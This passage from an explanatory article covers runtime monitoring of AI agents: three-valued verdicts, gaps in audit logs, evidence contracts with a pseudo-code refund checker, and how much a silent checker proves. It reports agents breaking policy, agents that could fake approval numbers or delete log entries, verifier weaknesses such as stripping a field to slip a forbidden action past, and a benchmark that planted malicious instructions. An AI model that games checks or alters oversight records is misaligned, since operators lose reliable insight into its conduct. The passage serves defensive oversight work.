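A live run adds another reason for having no verdict, namely that the deciding event may still be in the future. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give the standard treatment. Their rules are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes infinite sequences of events, whereas a monitor has only ever seen a finite beginning, or prefix. They give a rule three possible values after a prefix:

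- The value is true if every continuation of the prefix satisfies the rule.
- The value is false if no continuation does.
- Otherwise it is inconclusive.

One of their examples concerns C++ programs, which set up certain objects before the main part of the program starts, in an order the language leaves undefined. A thread that starts during this initialisation may rely on a lock that doesn't exist yet, so the rule is that no thread starts until initialisation has finished. The monitor first reports "inconclusive". It changes permanently to "false" if a thread starts before initialisation finishes, or to "true" if initialisation finishes first. The refund rule for a single complaint works the same way. Its verdict becomes "false" if the refund comes before the approval, or "true" if the approval comes first.

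Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor with only two values misleads its users, because it cannot distinguish a rule that is definitely satisfied from one the system could still break. If a refund monitor showed "true" from the start, a supervisor could not tell a complaint with an approval from one still waiting for one.

For some rules, no finite record can show whether the agent complied. Suppose complaints keep arriving and the rule is that every complaint eventually gets a reply. After any finite number of events, the agent could still answer everything or leave some complaint unanswered forever. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix (the record so far) "ugly" if no further finite observation can lead to a verdict of true or false, and they call a rule monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) trace monitorability to Pnueli and Zaks, and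 report that deciding whether a rule is monitorable is PSPACE-complete for one common way of writing rules, so the computation can become very hard for large rules.

Engineers can often repair an unmonitorable rule by adding a deadline. If the agent must answer every complaint within 24 hours, a monitor can report a violation as soon as 24 hours pass without a reply.

A rule can be monitorable even if a monitor cannot confirm compliance during the run. The rule "the agent never issues a refund above $10,000" is monitorable because a single refund above that amount would prove a violation. If the agent keeps the rule, the monitor reports "inconclusive" until the run ends, since the next event could always be a refund of $10,001. A checker can return a pass only when the run has ended and the record is complete.

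Some later versions of the method replace "inconclusive" with "presumably true" and "presumably false". According to *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018), a monitor returns "presumably true" when a prohibition has not been broken so far. This is more informative, but a dashboard that shortened the label to "true" would report a pass when the monitor had merely seen no violation yet.

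A gatekeeper who must approve a program before it runs faces a different limit, which comes from what can be computed rather than from missing information. Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that even with the code and unlimited time, no checking procedure can confirm the safety of every program that never performs a forbidden action. Watching a program run can still confirm any violation that occurs.

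### An unfinished run is different from a record with gaps

The method of Bauer and colleagues considers every possible future but assumes that the record of the past is complete, so a gap in that record can lead to a definite verdict that is wrong. Suppose a supervisor approves a refund by phone, the recorder misses the call, and the agent then issues the refund. The record contains a refund with no approval, so the monitor reports "false". That verdict is final, even if a later entry confirms the approval. To handle both missing past events and an unknown future, a checker has to consider every possible past that fits the record, together with every possible future.

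The difference affects what an operator should do next. The operator can wait for an unfinished run to end, but if the recorder missed the approval, waiting won't help, and somebody has to find the phone records or ask the supervisor.

*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) defines several verdicts for a monitor that receives a "visible trace", which leaves out facts the monitor cannot observe. Besides true and false, the monitor can report that the rule will remain undefined however the run continues, so an operator knows that waiting will not settle the question. It can also report that the answer is unknown but that, from its point of view, a violation can no longer occur, or that satisfaction can no longer occur. A general "unknown" covers the rest.

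Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, divide missing information more finely, into four ways a log can be incomplete. The examples and remedies below show how this division would apply to the refund agent.

| Kind of incompleteness | Refund example | What could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective: the fact needs human judgment | Whether the supervisor's reason was adequate | A person reviews the case |
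| Future: the event may still happen | A reply that is due within 30 days | Time |
| Spatial: another site holds the information | Approvals stored on a different server | That server's log |
| Past: the log may omit moments that occurred | An outage of the recorder before the refund | A backup or a second source, if one exists |

### Auditing a log that is still growing

Garg and colleagues designed their method for audits under privacy law, in particular HIPAA, the US law on health information. Some of HIPAA's clauses depend on facts that no log contains. For example, a hospital may send a dead patient's information to the police if it believes the death was suspicious. Auditors therefore cannot wait for complete logs before they start.

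Their method marks each basic fact as true, false or unknown. It then simplifies the policy by replacing the known facts with their values and leaving the unknown ones in place. The result, which they call the residual policy, is shorter and contains only facts that could not be settled from the log. When the log grows, the auditor runs the method again on the residual policy.

Suppose that supervisors can approve refunds above $500 on a dashboard, which the operator logs, or by phone, which the operator doesn't. The log contains an $820 refund with a dashboard approval and a $640 refund without one. The first refund drops out because its approval is known. The residual policy then has two parts:

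- A supervisor approved the $640 refund by phone before the agent issued it.
- Any other refund above $500 that later turns up also had an approval.

This is more useful than "not observable" alone, because the auditor learns whom to ask and about what. The second part stays because a later version of the log may include refunds missing from this one. If the operator can show that the refund log is complete, the second part can be dropped and one phone call settles the audit.

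Garg and colleagues prove that each round finishes and that the residual policy is equivalent to the original one on every extension of the log. A policy about "all messages" covers infinitely many possible messages, so to ensure that each round finishes, they restrict the form such policies can take. Only a finite number of cases then matter in each round, and a program can find them in the log.

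They also prove that if the method finds a policy true or false on one log, it finds the same on every log that adds information without changing existing entries. To test any checker for this property, one can take a record that it passed, add an event that the recorder could have missed, and run the checker again. If the verdict changes from a pass to a violation, the first verdict was not justified. A checker that treats an empty refund log as "no refunds" fails this test when a late entry for a large unapproved refund is added.

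The method evaluates rules clause by clause, so it has the same weakness as Kleene's tables. For the refund with the missing country, the residual policy would still include the check for whether the customer was domestic, and an auditor might spend time finding an answer that cannot affect the verdict.

Garg and colleagues estimate that, of the 84 HIPAA clauses about sending health information, a program could settle every basic fact in 17 and at least 80% of the basic facts in another 24. In the other 43, more than half of the total, people would have to judge more than 20% of the basic facts. These estimates are for the text of the law, and a hospital with poor logs would leave more for people to judge.

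### What 456 telecom runs left undecided

Huang applied several checking methods to the same set of agent runs to see what each method added and what all of them missed. The runs come from the telecom part of the τ²-bench benchmark, in which an agent helps simulated customers with phone problems. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and it attempted each of the 114 tasks four times, for 456 runs.

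| Method added | What it looks for | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | Whether the run reached the required outcome | 231 |
| Rule checker | Violations of rules taken from the company's policy | 391 |
| Support check | Claims and purchases that the agent's own readings do not support | 401 |
| Early-warning monitor | Patterns early in a run that tend to precede a failing score | 407 |

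The rule checker made the biggest difference. In one run, the agent looked up a suspended line, saw that its contract had ended and restored it, which the rules prohibit. The benchmark scored the run as a success because the task required only that the agent transfer the customer to a human, which it did. The prohibition applied in 32 runs. The agent broke it in 30 of them, and the benchmark counted 22 of those 30 as successes. The total excludes a formatting rule that the agent broke in 452 runs, because including it would have flagged nearly every run.

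The support check covers a different kind of error. In one run, the agent twice told a customer that they had plenty of data left, then sold them a $2 top-up. The sale broke no rules because they required the agent to check the customer's usage before a top-up but not to act sensibly on the result.

The early-warning monitor contributes less than it appears to in the table. Huang trained it to predict which runs the benchmark would fail, but the benchmark passed all six runs that only the monitor flagged, so those flags were false alarms as predictions of the score. The monitor also caught none of the 30 forbidden restorations. A checker trained on another checker's verdicts tends to miss the same things, so agreement between the two is poor evidence that either is right.

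None of the four methods flagged the other 49 runs, but Huang states that this is not evidence of compliance. Each method tests for one kind of failure, and a run that failed in a different way would pass all four. For instance, the rule about ended contracts refers to what the customer database showed. If the database was out of date, the agent might have restored a line whose contract had actually ended, and no method had access to the contract's true state. To learn more about the 49 runs, somebody would have to audit them independently or write a checker for failures the existing methods do not cover.

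Huang records the results in a ledger that gives each requirement one of three statuses. A requirement is "established" if the evidence meets a standard fixed in advance, "addressed but not established" if a method covers it but the evidence falls short, and "unaddressed" if no method covers it. The ledger also distinguishes a method that ran and found nothing from one that was configured but never ran. The release gate in *Silent Success* failed to make this distinction.

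Of the 20 rules, the ledger lists seven as established, and only for these 456 runs, because each applied at least once and the agent never broke it. The other 13 had at least one violation. A claim about the agent's future behaviour would need more evidence. For the limit of one tool call per message, which the agent never broke, Huang puts the upper limit on the violation rate at about 2.6% with 95% confidence. That figure would be 0.66% if all 456 runs were independent, but four attempts at the same task are not.

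Huang sets out several limits of the study. The 20 rules are one audited reading of one policy. A second program agreed with the rule checker on every run, but it used the same reading, so their agreement tests the code and not the interpretation. The support check and the monitor are simple substitutes for published methods. The counts therefore show how the ledger works but are a poor guide to how often current agents fail.

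### Getting the missing evidence after deployment

Behera and Payal built a benchmark that deliberately provides insufficient evidence before deployment. Each item is a pair of simulated worlds in which an agent proposes an update, such as a new rule for who may use a system. The two worlds produce the same audit record for 50 rounds, but the update is safe in one and harmful in the other.

In one example, a hospital tests a rule for giving on-call doctors temporary permission to export records. In the safe case, every permission expires before the next shift. In the harmful case, a separate program renews some of them, and a later change sends more patients' records through the sessions that stay open. The audit before deployment covers neither the renewal program nor the later change, so the hospital sees the same clean record in both cases.

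The records matched exactly in all 13,600 rounds of the benchmark's 272 pairs. Behera and Payal ran nine decision rules on these pairs, from "always hold the update back" to adaptive statistical tests. Each rule made the same decisions in both worlds of every pair. The theorem guarantees this, so the result confirms that the benchmark leaks no hidden information. It does not show that the nine rules are bad or that such pairs are common in practice.

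The researchers then let a monitor collect new evidence about harm after the update. For each group of people affected, the monitor keeps a range of plausible harm rates, which narrows as outcomes arrive. It approves the update if every group's range lies at or below 15%, holds it if any group's range lies entirely above 15%, and otherwise returns "cannot determine". If the operator declares that the data collection is biased, it returns "unsupported" instead. After n outcomes in a group, the range extends on each side of the observed rate by

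√( ln(2/a) / 2n ), where a = 0.05 / (G × n × (n + 1))

and G is the number of groups. With two groups and 1,000 outcomes in one of them, this comes to about 9.5 percentage points. If the observed harm rate is 10%, the range runs from 0.5% to 19.5%, and the monitor cannot decide. With 10,000 outcomes the margin is about 3.4 points, the range ends at 13.4%, and the group no longer stands in the way of approval.

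On the 272 pairs, the monitor met the researchers' standard for a correct decision in every world after 20,000 attempted observations. In a second test, which varied the difficulty across 18 settings, it reached the required reliability in only four, and about 70% of the simulated runs were still undecided at 20,000 observations. A group that makes up 2% of the population supplies only about 400 of those 20,000 outcomes. The resulting margin of error is about 14 points, which is larger than the distance between the true harm rates and the threshold in that test, at most 10 points.

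Some of this indecision came from the formula rather than the data. Using the same outcomes, a less cautious statistical method that is valid under the same assumptions reached the required reliability in nine of the 18 settings. As with Kleene's tables, a checker can return "cannot determine" because the evidence is insufficient or because its method is too crude. Trying a better method takes less work than collecting more data, so it is worth doing first.

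The monitor's guarantee also assumes that missing outcomes are unrelated to harm. If people who were harmed were less likely to report back, the ranges would narrow around a harm rate that is too low, and the monitor could approve a harmful update. The monitor cannot detect this from the outcomes it receives, so the operator must find out separately why outcomes are missing.

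## Evidence contracts: the events a conclusion requires

An evidence contract lists the events that must be in the record before a checker may return a given verdict. It is fixed before anyone looks at the results. For the refund agent, the operator would write down the rule and when it applies, the events and fields the checker needs, the sources it accepts, the period the recording must cover, the number of events to expect, and the verdict for each missing item.

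### Events, fields and sources

The refund rule applies whenever the agent issues a refund above $500. To decide whether the agent followed it, the checker needs refund events and approval events, with a request ID linking each approval to its refund. An approval must include the amount, because otherwise a supervisor's consent to a $520 refund would also cover one of $820. It must also identify the approver so that the checker can tell a supervisor from another piece of software. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a minimum record for agent events in general, which also includes the policy version. This matters if the operator lowers the limit from $1,000 to $500 halfway through a month.

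Assay's *ADR-006*, a design document for a tool that records and restricts agents, uses "evidence contract" in a narrower sense. Its contract fixes the format of each record, including the producer, sequence number and a hash of the content. It does not list the events that a verdict requires, so a log with no approvals could still follow the format.

A contract also has to specify whose records count. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hard evidence from soft evidence. An event is hard evidence for a property if a fixed procedure can accept or reject the property by examining the event and an outside reference, without access to the agent's internal state. Otherwise it is soft evidence, because its value depends on whether the agent's own account is correct. The refund agent's message "my supervisor agreed" is soft evidence, while an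 approval number that the checker can look up in the approval service is hard evidence, because the lookup gives the same answer whether or not the agent is honest.

Ng and colleagues define an evidence chain as a selection of events that contains hard evidence for every requirement of a task. They propose that the software around an agent should accept a task as finished only if it can assemble such a chain. A coding task might have one requirement, that the developer's tests pass, which the software can verify by rerunning them. Of the 12 public agent systems they examined, only two documented this kind of check. Some of the other ten may have undocumented checks.

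An evidence chain needs only one suitable event for each requirement, which works well for duties such as running the tests. But the refund rule is a restriction, and no single refund or approval can show that the agent issued no other large refunds. The operator can fix this by also requiring that the number of refunds in the log equal the number on the bank statement.

Even an official-looking source can be unsuitable if the thing under examination controls the value that the check reads. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, call such a check self-attested. They found an example in their own software, which logs the name of the checker that judged each piece of work. According to the documentation, the surrounding system supplied that name, but the code read it from the checker. A checker could therefore have given a false name, and the log's hash chain would have preserved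 it. They fixed this by using the name that the system already had. For the same reason, the refund checker should take the approver's identity from the approval service, not from a field that the agent fills in.

### Showing that the recording was complete

The contract sets a period for each kind of event. For refunds it is the whole run, and for approvals it is the time up to the refund. The contract must also specify what would show that the recording was complete.

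Sequence numbers can reveal some losses. Every record in Assay's format has a counter that starts at zero, so a jump from 41 to 43 means a record is missing. The approval service should number approvals itself. If the recorder did, a disconnected approval channel would leave no jump, because the recorder would number only what it received. A counter also doesn't reveal that somebody cut off the end of a log, so Bhardwaj and colleagues' verifier compares the log with a separately stored count of the worker's attempts. If the verifier can't run a check, it exits with an error code so that missing evidence doesn't let a software build pass.

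Brömme turns this comparison into a measure called mandatory-event coverage:

C = M / N

N is the number of events that should have occurred under a policy defined independently of the log, and M is the number of those events with at least one validated record. If the bank statement shows 200 large refunds in a month and the log has valid entries for 190 of them, coverage is 95%. Ten duplicate entries in the log would not change this, because each expected event counts only once. An operator who took N from the log would get 190 out of 190, because the log does not contain the ten missing refunds. Brömme's paper is conceptual and does not test the measure on a real system, but the repaired release gate relied on the same comparison.

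Approvals are a poor choice of expected event for the refund rule. If the agent issues a refund without approval, coverage falls just as it would if the recorder had lost an approval, so a drop could mean either a violation or a recording fault. A better choice is an event that occurs with or without approval, such as an entry that the approval service writes for every request, whether the supervisor approves, refuses or never answers. Brömme's list of events that a system should always capture includes refusals as well as approvals.

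*Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) applies the same principle to orders that restrict an agent, such as an order to stop. It is one person's draft, submitted to the IETF, which publishes internet standards. Suppose an operator orders two payment gateways to freeze refunds. Under the draft, the checker fixes the list of two gateways before it reads any acknowledgements. If only one gateway acknowledges the order, the result cannot be a pass. A checker that built its list from the acknowledgements would list only that gateway and find nothing missing. If an order turns out to have no targets, the draft requires the report to keep the order and give the reason.

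Bhardwaj and colleagues found a related mistake in a checker for invented legal citations. The checker built its search pattern from a reference list of law reports, so it recognised only citations to reports on that list. When the researchers gave it a made-up case from an unlisted report, it found no citations and passed the document. Invented citations are especially likely to name an unlisted report, so the checker was especially likely to miss the citations it was meant to catch.

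### The refund contract in pseudo-code

The contract below combines these parts for the refund agent. The expected number of refunds comes from the bank, which also records refunds the agent made outside the refund tool.

```
CONTRACT  refund approval, version 1
rule        no refund above $500 without an earlier human approval
refunds     from the refund tool: request ID, amount, time
approvals   from the approval service: request ID, amount,
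            approver, time
complete    refunds: for the whole run
            approvals: from the start of the run to the refund
            (no sequence number missing, no field empty)
expected    the number of refunds on the bank statement

judge(run):
    large      = logged refunds above $500
    unapproved = refunds in large with no matching earlier approval

    # Is a violation already proven?
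    for r in unapproved:
        if approvals_complete(run.start, r.time):
            return "violation"

    # Could a missing event change the answer?
    if unapproved is not empty:
        return "not observable"
    if not refunds_complete(run.start, run.end):
        return "not observable"
    if count(logged refunds) != count(refunds on bank statement):
        return "not observable"

    # Nothing that the contract requires is missing
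    if large is empty:
        return "not applicable"
    return "pass"

# If judge stops before it returns a verdict: "checker error"
```

The five runs from the opening section get the same verdicts as before, each at a different point in the code:

- **Approved refund.** The run gets through every test and reaches the last line, which returns "pass".
- **Unapproved refund.** The first loop returns "violation".
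- **Refund with approvals unrecorded.** The loop returns nothing, because the checker cannot confirm that the approval log is complete. The next test returns "not observable".
- **Small refunds only.** The log and the bank statement both show two refunds, so the counts match and the code goes on to return "not applicable".
- **Crashed checker.** The code stops before it returns anything, so the program that called it reports a checker error.

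The order of the tests matters when a run has more than one problem. Suppose the log shows an $820 refund without approval, the approval log is complete, and the bank statement lists a second refund that the log lacks. If the code compared the counts first, it would return "not observable" because of the missing second refund and hide the proven violation in the first.

The checker has to run its tests for missing refunds before its test for "not applicable". Otherwise, it would return "not applicable" for any refund log that had lost its entries.

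The effect of a missing item depends on what else is in the record:

| Missing item | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An approval for a large refund, when the approval log is complete | Violation |
| Part of the approval log before a large refund that has no approval | Not observable |
| Part of the approval log, when every large refund has an approval | No effect, so a pass is still possible |
| The approver's name in the only approval for a large refund | Not observable |
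| A refund that appears on the bank statement | Not observable, unless the record already proves a violation |
| The bank statement | Not observable, unless the record already proves a violation |
| The checker's own settings, such as the $500 limit | Checker error |

If the bank statement is unavailable, the checker must count the comparison as a mismatch. Otherwise, a null value could pass, as it did in the release gate. If the statement includes request IDs, the checker should match them individually, because a duplicate entry could offset a missing one in the total.

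### Why proven violations come first

In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) use the same order in a benchmark for agents that work with files, web pages and office tools. They planted malicious instructions in 328 test cases and ran each case with 20 combinations of language model and agent software, for 6,560 runs. For every case, they decided in advance which events would count as unsafe, such as protected data appearing in an email. A run is unsafe if any of those events is in the record, even if a nonessential record is later lost. If there is no such event, the checker checks whether the records are good enough to support a verdict of "safe". If they aren't, the run is inconclusive.

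The researchers classified 4,461 runs (68%) as unsafe. The rates they report imply that about 130 runs were inconclusive. In about 540 of the safe runs, the record neither confirmed that the agent had encountered the planted instruction nor showed the agent defending itself. These runs resemble a month in which the refund agent issued only small refunds, except that missing evidence of contact does not prove there was no contact. Zhou and colleagues do not count these runs as safe handling of a risk. By their measure, agents handled the risk safely in 22.2% of the conclusive runs. Counting every run without an unsafe event as a success would have raised the figure to 32%.

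*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives violations the same priority for agents that modify engineering designs. Its framework keeps separate lists of confirmed violations and required facts that are still unknown. A confirmed violation produces a negative result. If there are only unknowns, the change goes on hold, and a positive result requires both lists to be empty. A negative result still includes any unknowns. This would be a useful addition to the refund contract, because an operator who hears only about the violation might deal with it and never look for the refund missing from the log.

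Ardur's *Verifier Contract v0.1*, a specification for checking an agent's actions one at a time, mostly puts the completeness test first. Its verdicts are "compliant", "violation" and "insufficient evidence", and it forbids treating insufficient evidence as compliance. A separate document defining the agent's mission lists the fields every event must have. If a field is missing, the verifier returns "insufficient evidence" before it examines budgets or policy, so the code that applies the policy never has to deal with an empty required field.

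The disadvantage is that a missing detail can hide a clear violation. In one of the specification's examples, an agent with a budget of zero external messages sends a message on Slack, and the verdict is a violation. Without the event's required timestamp, the published pseudo-code would have returned "insufficient evidence", even though the remaining fields showed that the agent had exceeded its budget.

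This matters most when the verdict decides whether an action is allowed. Ardur lets each deployment choose whether to block an action when evidence is insufficient or to allow it and record the verdict. Under the lenient setting, the Slack message without a timestamp could be sent, so anyone who can remove a field from an event could get a forbidden action past the verifier. An operator who uses Ardur's order should choose the blocking setting.

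Ardur's verifier also checks only the events it receives. Its strictest profile links each action's record to the previous one, which can expose a missing step. But if an agent acts outside the monitored path, there may be no later event whose link would reveal the gap. The bank statement in the refund contract covers this case, because the bank records the refund however the agent made it.

### Who owed the missing record

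Abak's draft does not allow a checker to return a fail solely because evidence is missing. Bhardwaj and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a checker should reject work if the agent failed to produce something it was responsible for.

In this system, an AI worker attempts a task, and a separate checker then returns "pass", "reject" or "incapacity". After a rejection, the worker may try again until it runs out of allowed attempts. "Incapacity" means that the checker could not judge the attempt, and it ends the run.

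When a checker finds that a file is damaged, the correct verdict depends on who was responsible for the file. If the worker was supposed to write it, the checker should reject the work so that the worker can repair it. If the file is the checker's own reference data, another attempt is pointless because the worker is not allowed to change it. The error may look identical in both cases, so the checker cannot tell them apart by examining the damage. The task's author has already assigned responsibility by listing the files that the worker must not change, originally to prevent tampering. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore let the checker report "incapacity" only if someone called it incorrectly or if a file on that list is missing or unreadable.

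They wrote this rule after making the opposite mistake. Twenty-four of their own checkers returned "incapacity" for empty or damaged work, which ended runs even though the worker could have fixed the problem. The mistake also distorted their measurements. They had tested the checkers on 233 deliberately damaged pieces of work, but 84 (36%) counted as "not judged" and were left out of the error rate, which looked perfect for the rest. A verdict of "not observable" can hide failures too, if a checker uses it for work it should have rejected.

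A checker may also pass missing work. One checker in *Bounded Loops* required a set of accounts to have equal debits and credits and a category for every transaction. An empty set of accounts meets both conditions, so a worker could pass by deleting everything. The repaired checker also confirms that all the original transactions are still there. *Bounded Loops* reports that 47 checkers in its own collection could return vacuous passes of this kind.

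The positions of Abak and of Bhardwaj and colleagues are compatible because they concern different kinds of absence. A gateway's acknowledgement can get lost in transit, so its absence has several possible explanations. If a checker opens the folder where the worker had to leave a file and finds it empty, it has observed the absence directly. Abak allows for such observations. For example, a record that a deadline passed without an acknowledgement is evidence about that deadline, but an empty log is not evidence of anything.

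Another fault in the same system shows that responsibility alone is not enough to support a conclusion. A worker used up all its attempts, and the log recorded each one as a failure. The worker's program had exited without doing anything because the system had withheld a setting it needed. The worker was responsible for the missing work but never had a chance to produce it.

These cases suggest three questions about any missing item:

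- Did the agent have a duty, fixed before the run, to produce it?
- Does evidence other than the agent's own report show that the agent had the chance to produce it?
- Could the checker see everywhere the item should have been?

If the answer to all three questions is yes, the absence counts against the agent. If the operator's recorder should have supplied the item, the verdict is "not observable", unless the rest of the record settles the question. If the checker's own files are missing, the result is a checker error.

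A missing item counts only as a breach of the duty to produce it. Suppose the refund agent must file a note for every large refund, and one note is missing. The agent broke the filing rule, but the missing note does not show that nobody approved the refund. The checker has to use the approval log to decide whether anyone did.

An operator can reduce the number of undecided runs by making the agent responsible for more of the evidence. For example, a new rule might require the agent to attach an approval number to every large refund. A refund without a number would then violate the rule even if the approval channel had been down. The checker would still have to look up each number in the approval service, because an agent could make one up. The drawback is that a refund that a supervisor approved by phone without issuing a number would also violate the rule.

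The agent must not be able to alter records that others are responsible for supplying. If it can delete entries from the approval log, it may be able to turn a violation into a "not observable" result. The system in *Bounded Loops* stops a run if the worker changes a protected file, and it keeps its log where the worker cannot write.

### Omitted events, false events and incomplete counts

Evidence contracts can leave out the event that matters. The refund contract covers only refunds of money, so if the agent gave a customer $800 in store credit, the checker would return "not applicable". Wang and colleagues found this problem in their own prototypes when some tests exposed mandatory checks that the software had omitted. They report no hazardous changes in 29 cases, but describe this result as conformance with a fixed set of specifications, not as a probability of safety.

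An operator can use a broader measure to look for signs of events that nobody thought to list in the contract. If the total cost of settling complaints is higher than the total of logged refunds, the agent may be compensating customers in a way the contract does not cover, such as store credit. The operator can then add that event to the next version. Finalizing the contract before the run also helps, because someone who writes it afterwards could require only the events that the log happens to contain.

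Events in the record can also be false. Brömme explains that a matching hash shows that a record has not changed since someone computed the hash, and a signature shows that a particular key signed it. Neither shows that the record is true. Someone who steals a supervisor's password can create an approval that meets every requirement of the contract. If a supervisor clicks "approve" without reading the request, the record is accurate but the approval is worthless. Full coverage would not reveal either problem. The operator could look for both by asking supervisors about a random sample of the approvals recorded under their names.

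The claim that a log is complete needs evidence too, and that evidence may itself be incomplete. For example, a bank statement covers one account, but the agent might have paid a refund from another. In Abak's draft, every list of expected targets has a label that marks its completeness as verified, declared but not verified, or unknown. A checker may still return a pass when completeness is only declared, but the report must show that limitation beside the result.

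A second source is useful even if it is imperfect. Suppose the recorder misses 5% of refunds and the bank statement misses 1%. If they fail independently, both miss 0.05% of refunds. If the recorder misses every refund that the statement misses, both miss 1%, which is 20 times as many. The second source should therefore share as little software, staff and equipment with the recorder as possible.

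Brömme acknowledges that no combination of counters, observers and gateway logs can show that nothing happened outside the system. A pass under the refund contract therefore depends on assumptions, such as all refunds leaving from one bank account. The operator should write these assumptions into the contract, where somebody in the accounts department can notice if one is wrong.

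## How much a silent checker proves, and how to test it

An agent may have broken the rule during a run even if the checker raised no alarm. The probability of this depends on how often the agent breaks the rule, how often the recorder captures the events that would show a violation, and how often the checker flags a violation when those events are recorded.

### The probability of a violation after silence

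Let p be the share of runs in which the agent breaks the rule, among the runs to which the rule applies. Let c be coverage, here the probability that the recorder captures the relevant events of a run, and let s be the checker's sensitivity. Assume for now that the checker never raises a false alarm and that violations do not affect coverage. A run can then be silent in two ways:

- The agent broke the rule and the checker did not flag it. The checker flags a violation with probability c × s, so this happens with probability p(1 − cs).
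- The agent kept the rule, which happens with probability 1 − p.

The probability of a violation given silence is the share of silent runs that contain one:

P(violation | silence) = p(1 − cs) / (p(1 − cs) + 1 − p).

The table uses a sensitivity of 0.9. The 2% column describes the refund agent from the earlier pass-rate calculation, and the 50% column describes an agent that the operator has little reason to trust.

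| Coverage | Violation given silence, if p = 2% | Violation given silence, if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 35.5% |
| 0 | 2% | 50% |

A checker's silence doesn't change the operator's estimate of the probability of a violation if the checker has no coverage. With full coverage, silence is strong evidence against a violation, but it still leaves a 9.1% chance of one for the untrusted agent.

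A checker's silence multiplies the odds of a violation by 1 − cs, where c is coverage and s is sensitivity. An operator can use this to decide which of the two to improve. With coverage of 0.5 and sensitivity of 0.9, the multiplier is 0.55. Raising sensitivity to 1 would lower it only to 0.5, while raising coverage to 1 would lower it to 0.1.

The 1.1% for half coverage averages two very different groups. Among 1,000 runs with 20 violations in total, the recorder captures 500 runs, and the checker stays silent on 491 of them. On average, one of those 491 runs (0.2%) contains a violation, compared with ten of the 500 uncaptured runs (2%). An operator who knows which runs the recorder captured should use these two figures instead of the average.

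False alarms make silence weaker evidence. If the checker flags a share f of the compliant runs it observes, the multiplier becomes (1 − cs) / (1 − cf). A checker that flags compliant runs as often as violations has a multiplier of 1, so its silence is uninformative even at full coverage.

### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

The formula can settle an old dispute about whether absence of evidence is evidence of absence. Researchers often call a clinical trial "negative" if it finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) object that such a trial has usually failed to find evidence of a difference, which is not the same as showing that there is none.

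One of their examples compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The trial had 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested it needed 1,800. If the treatments had differed by the amount the researchers considered worthwhile, the trial would have had only a 5% chance of a significant result. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

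The trial had a sensitivity (s) of 5%. By convention, a significance test also has a false alarm rate (f) of about 5% when the treatments are equal. Because s and f are nearly equal, the multiplier is about 1, so the negative result provided almost no evidence about whether a worthwhile difference existed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, argues for the opposite slogan in an essay on the website Read the Sequences. The probability of a hypothesis before checking for a sign is a weighted average of its probabilities after seeing the sign and after not seeing it. So if seeing the sign would raise the probability, not seeing it must lower it. For the refund agent at full coverage, 1.8% of runs are flagged and certainly contain a violation, while the 98.2% that are silent have a 0.2% chance of containing one. The weighted average is the original 2%.

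Yudkowsky adds that a missing observation can be strong or very weak evidence, depending on how likely the cause was to produce that observation. Elliott Sober (2009) measures the strength of evidence by a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of an observation under two hypotheses. For a checker without false alarms, the likelihood ratio of silence is 1 − cs. In one of Sober's examples, a net with wide holes brings up no small fish from any lake, so the ratio is 1 and an empty net is no evidence about small fish.

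Silence from a checker without false alarms is therefore evidence of compliance whenever coverage and sensitivity are both above zero. Altman and Bland's slogan, "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence," is literally true if either is zero, and is still good practical advice if coverage times sensitivity is small. They recommend first asking whether "no evidence" means no information at all.

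Counting weak negative results as votes can also mislead. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five found a significant benefit, but together the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. The lack of significance in most trials had long delayed recognition of the treatment's value. An operator who counts 19 silent checkers against five alarms could make the same mistake if the silent ones had little chance of detecting the violation.

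### When violations make records disappear

So far we have assumed that the recorder is equally likely to capture compliant runs and violations. Suppose instead that the same fault that lets an unapproved refund through also tends to stop the recorder. Out of 1,000 runs, 20 are violations, and the recorder loses 18 of them along with 82 of the 980 compliant runs. It still captures 900 runs, so overall coverage is 90%.

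With c = 0.9, the formula gives a probability of about 0.4% for a violation given silence. The true figure is 1.8%, because the checker sees only two violations and flags 1.8 of them on average. The correct value for c is the coverage of violating runs, which is 10%. The coverage of compliant runs doesn't matter, because a checker without false alarms is silent about them whether or not it sees them.

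A lost record is now evidence of a violation. Of the 100 lost runs, 18 contain a violation, compared with 2% of all runs. Each lost run is still "not observable", because an 18% chance does not prove a violation. But an operator with time to investigate only a few runs should start with the lost ones. If the operator asked supervisors and customers about 30 lost runs chosen at random, about five would contain violations. The operator would then discover the problem, which can't be seen from the overall coverage figure of 90%.

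### What zero violations in many runs can show

The formula needs a value for p, which the operator may not know. A long series of observed runs without a violation sets an approximate upper limit on p. If the true rate is r and the runs are independent, the probability of no violations in n runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, the probability for 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so 300 runs without a violation would be surprising if the rate were much above 1%.

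To find the general limit at 95% confidence, we set (1 − r)ⁿ to 0.05 and solve for r. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the answer is close to

upper limit = 3 / n.

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths in their series of operations. Eypasch and colleagues state the rule for more than 30 patients and call the limit the "maximum risk". "Maximum" is too strong, because a higher rate can still produce a series with no events by luck, with a probability below 5%.

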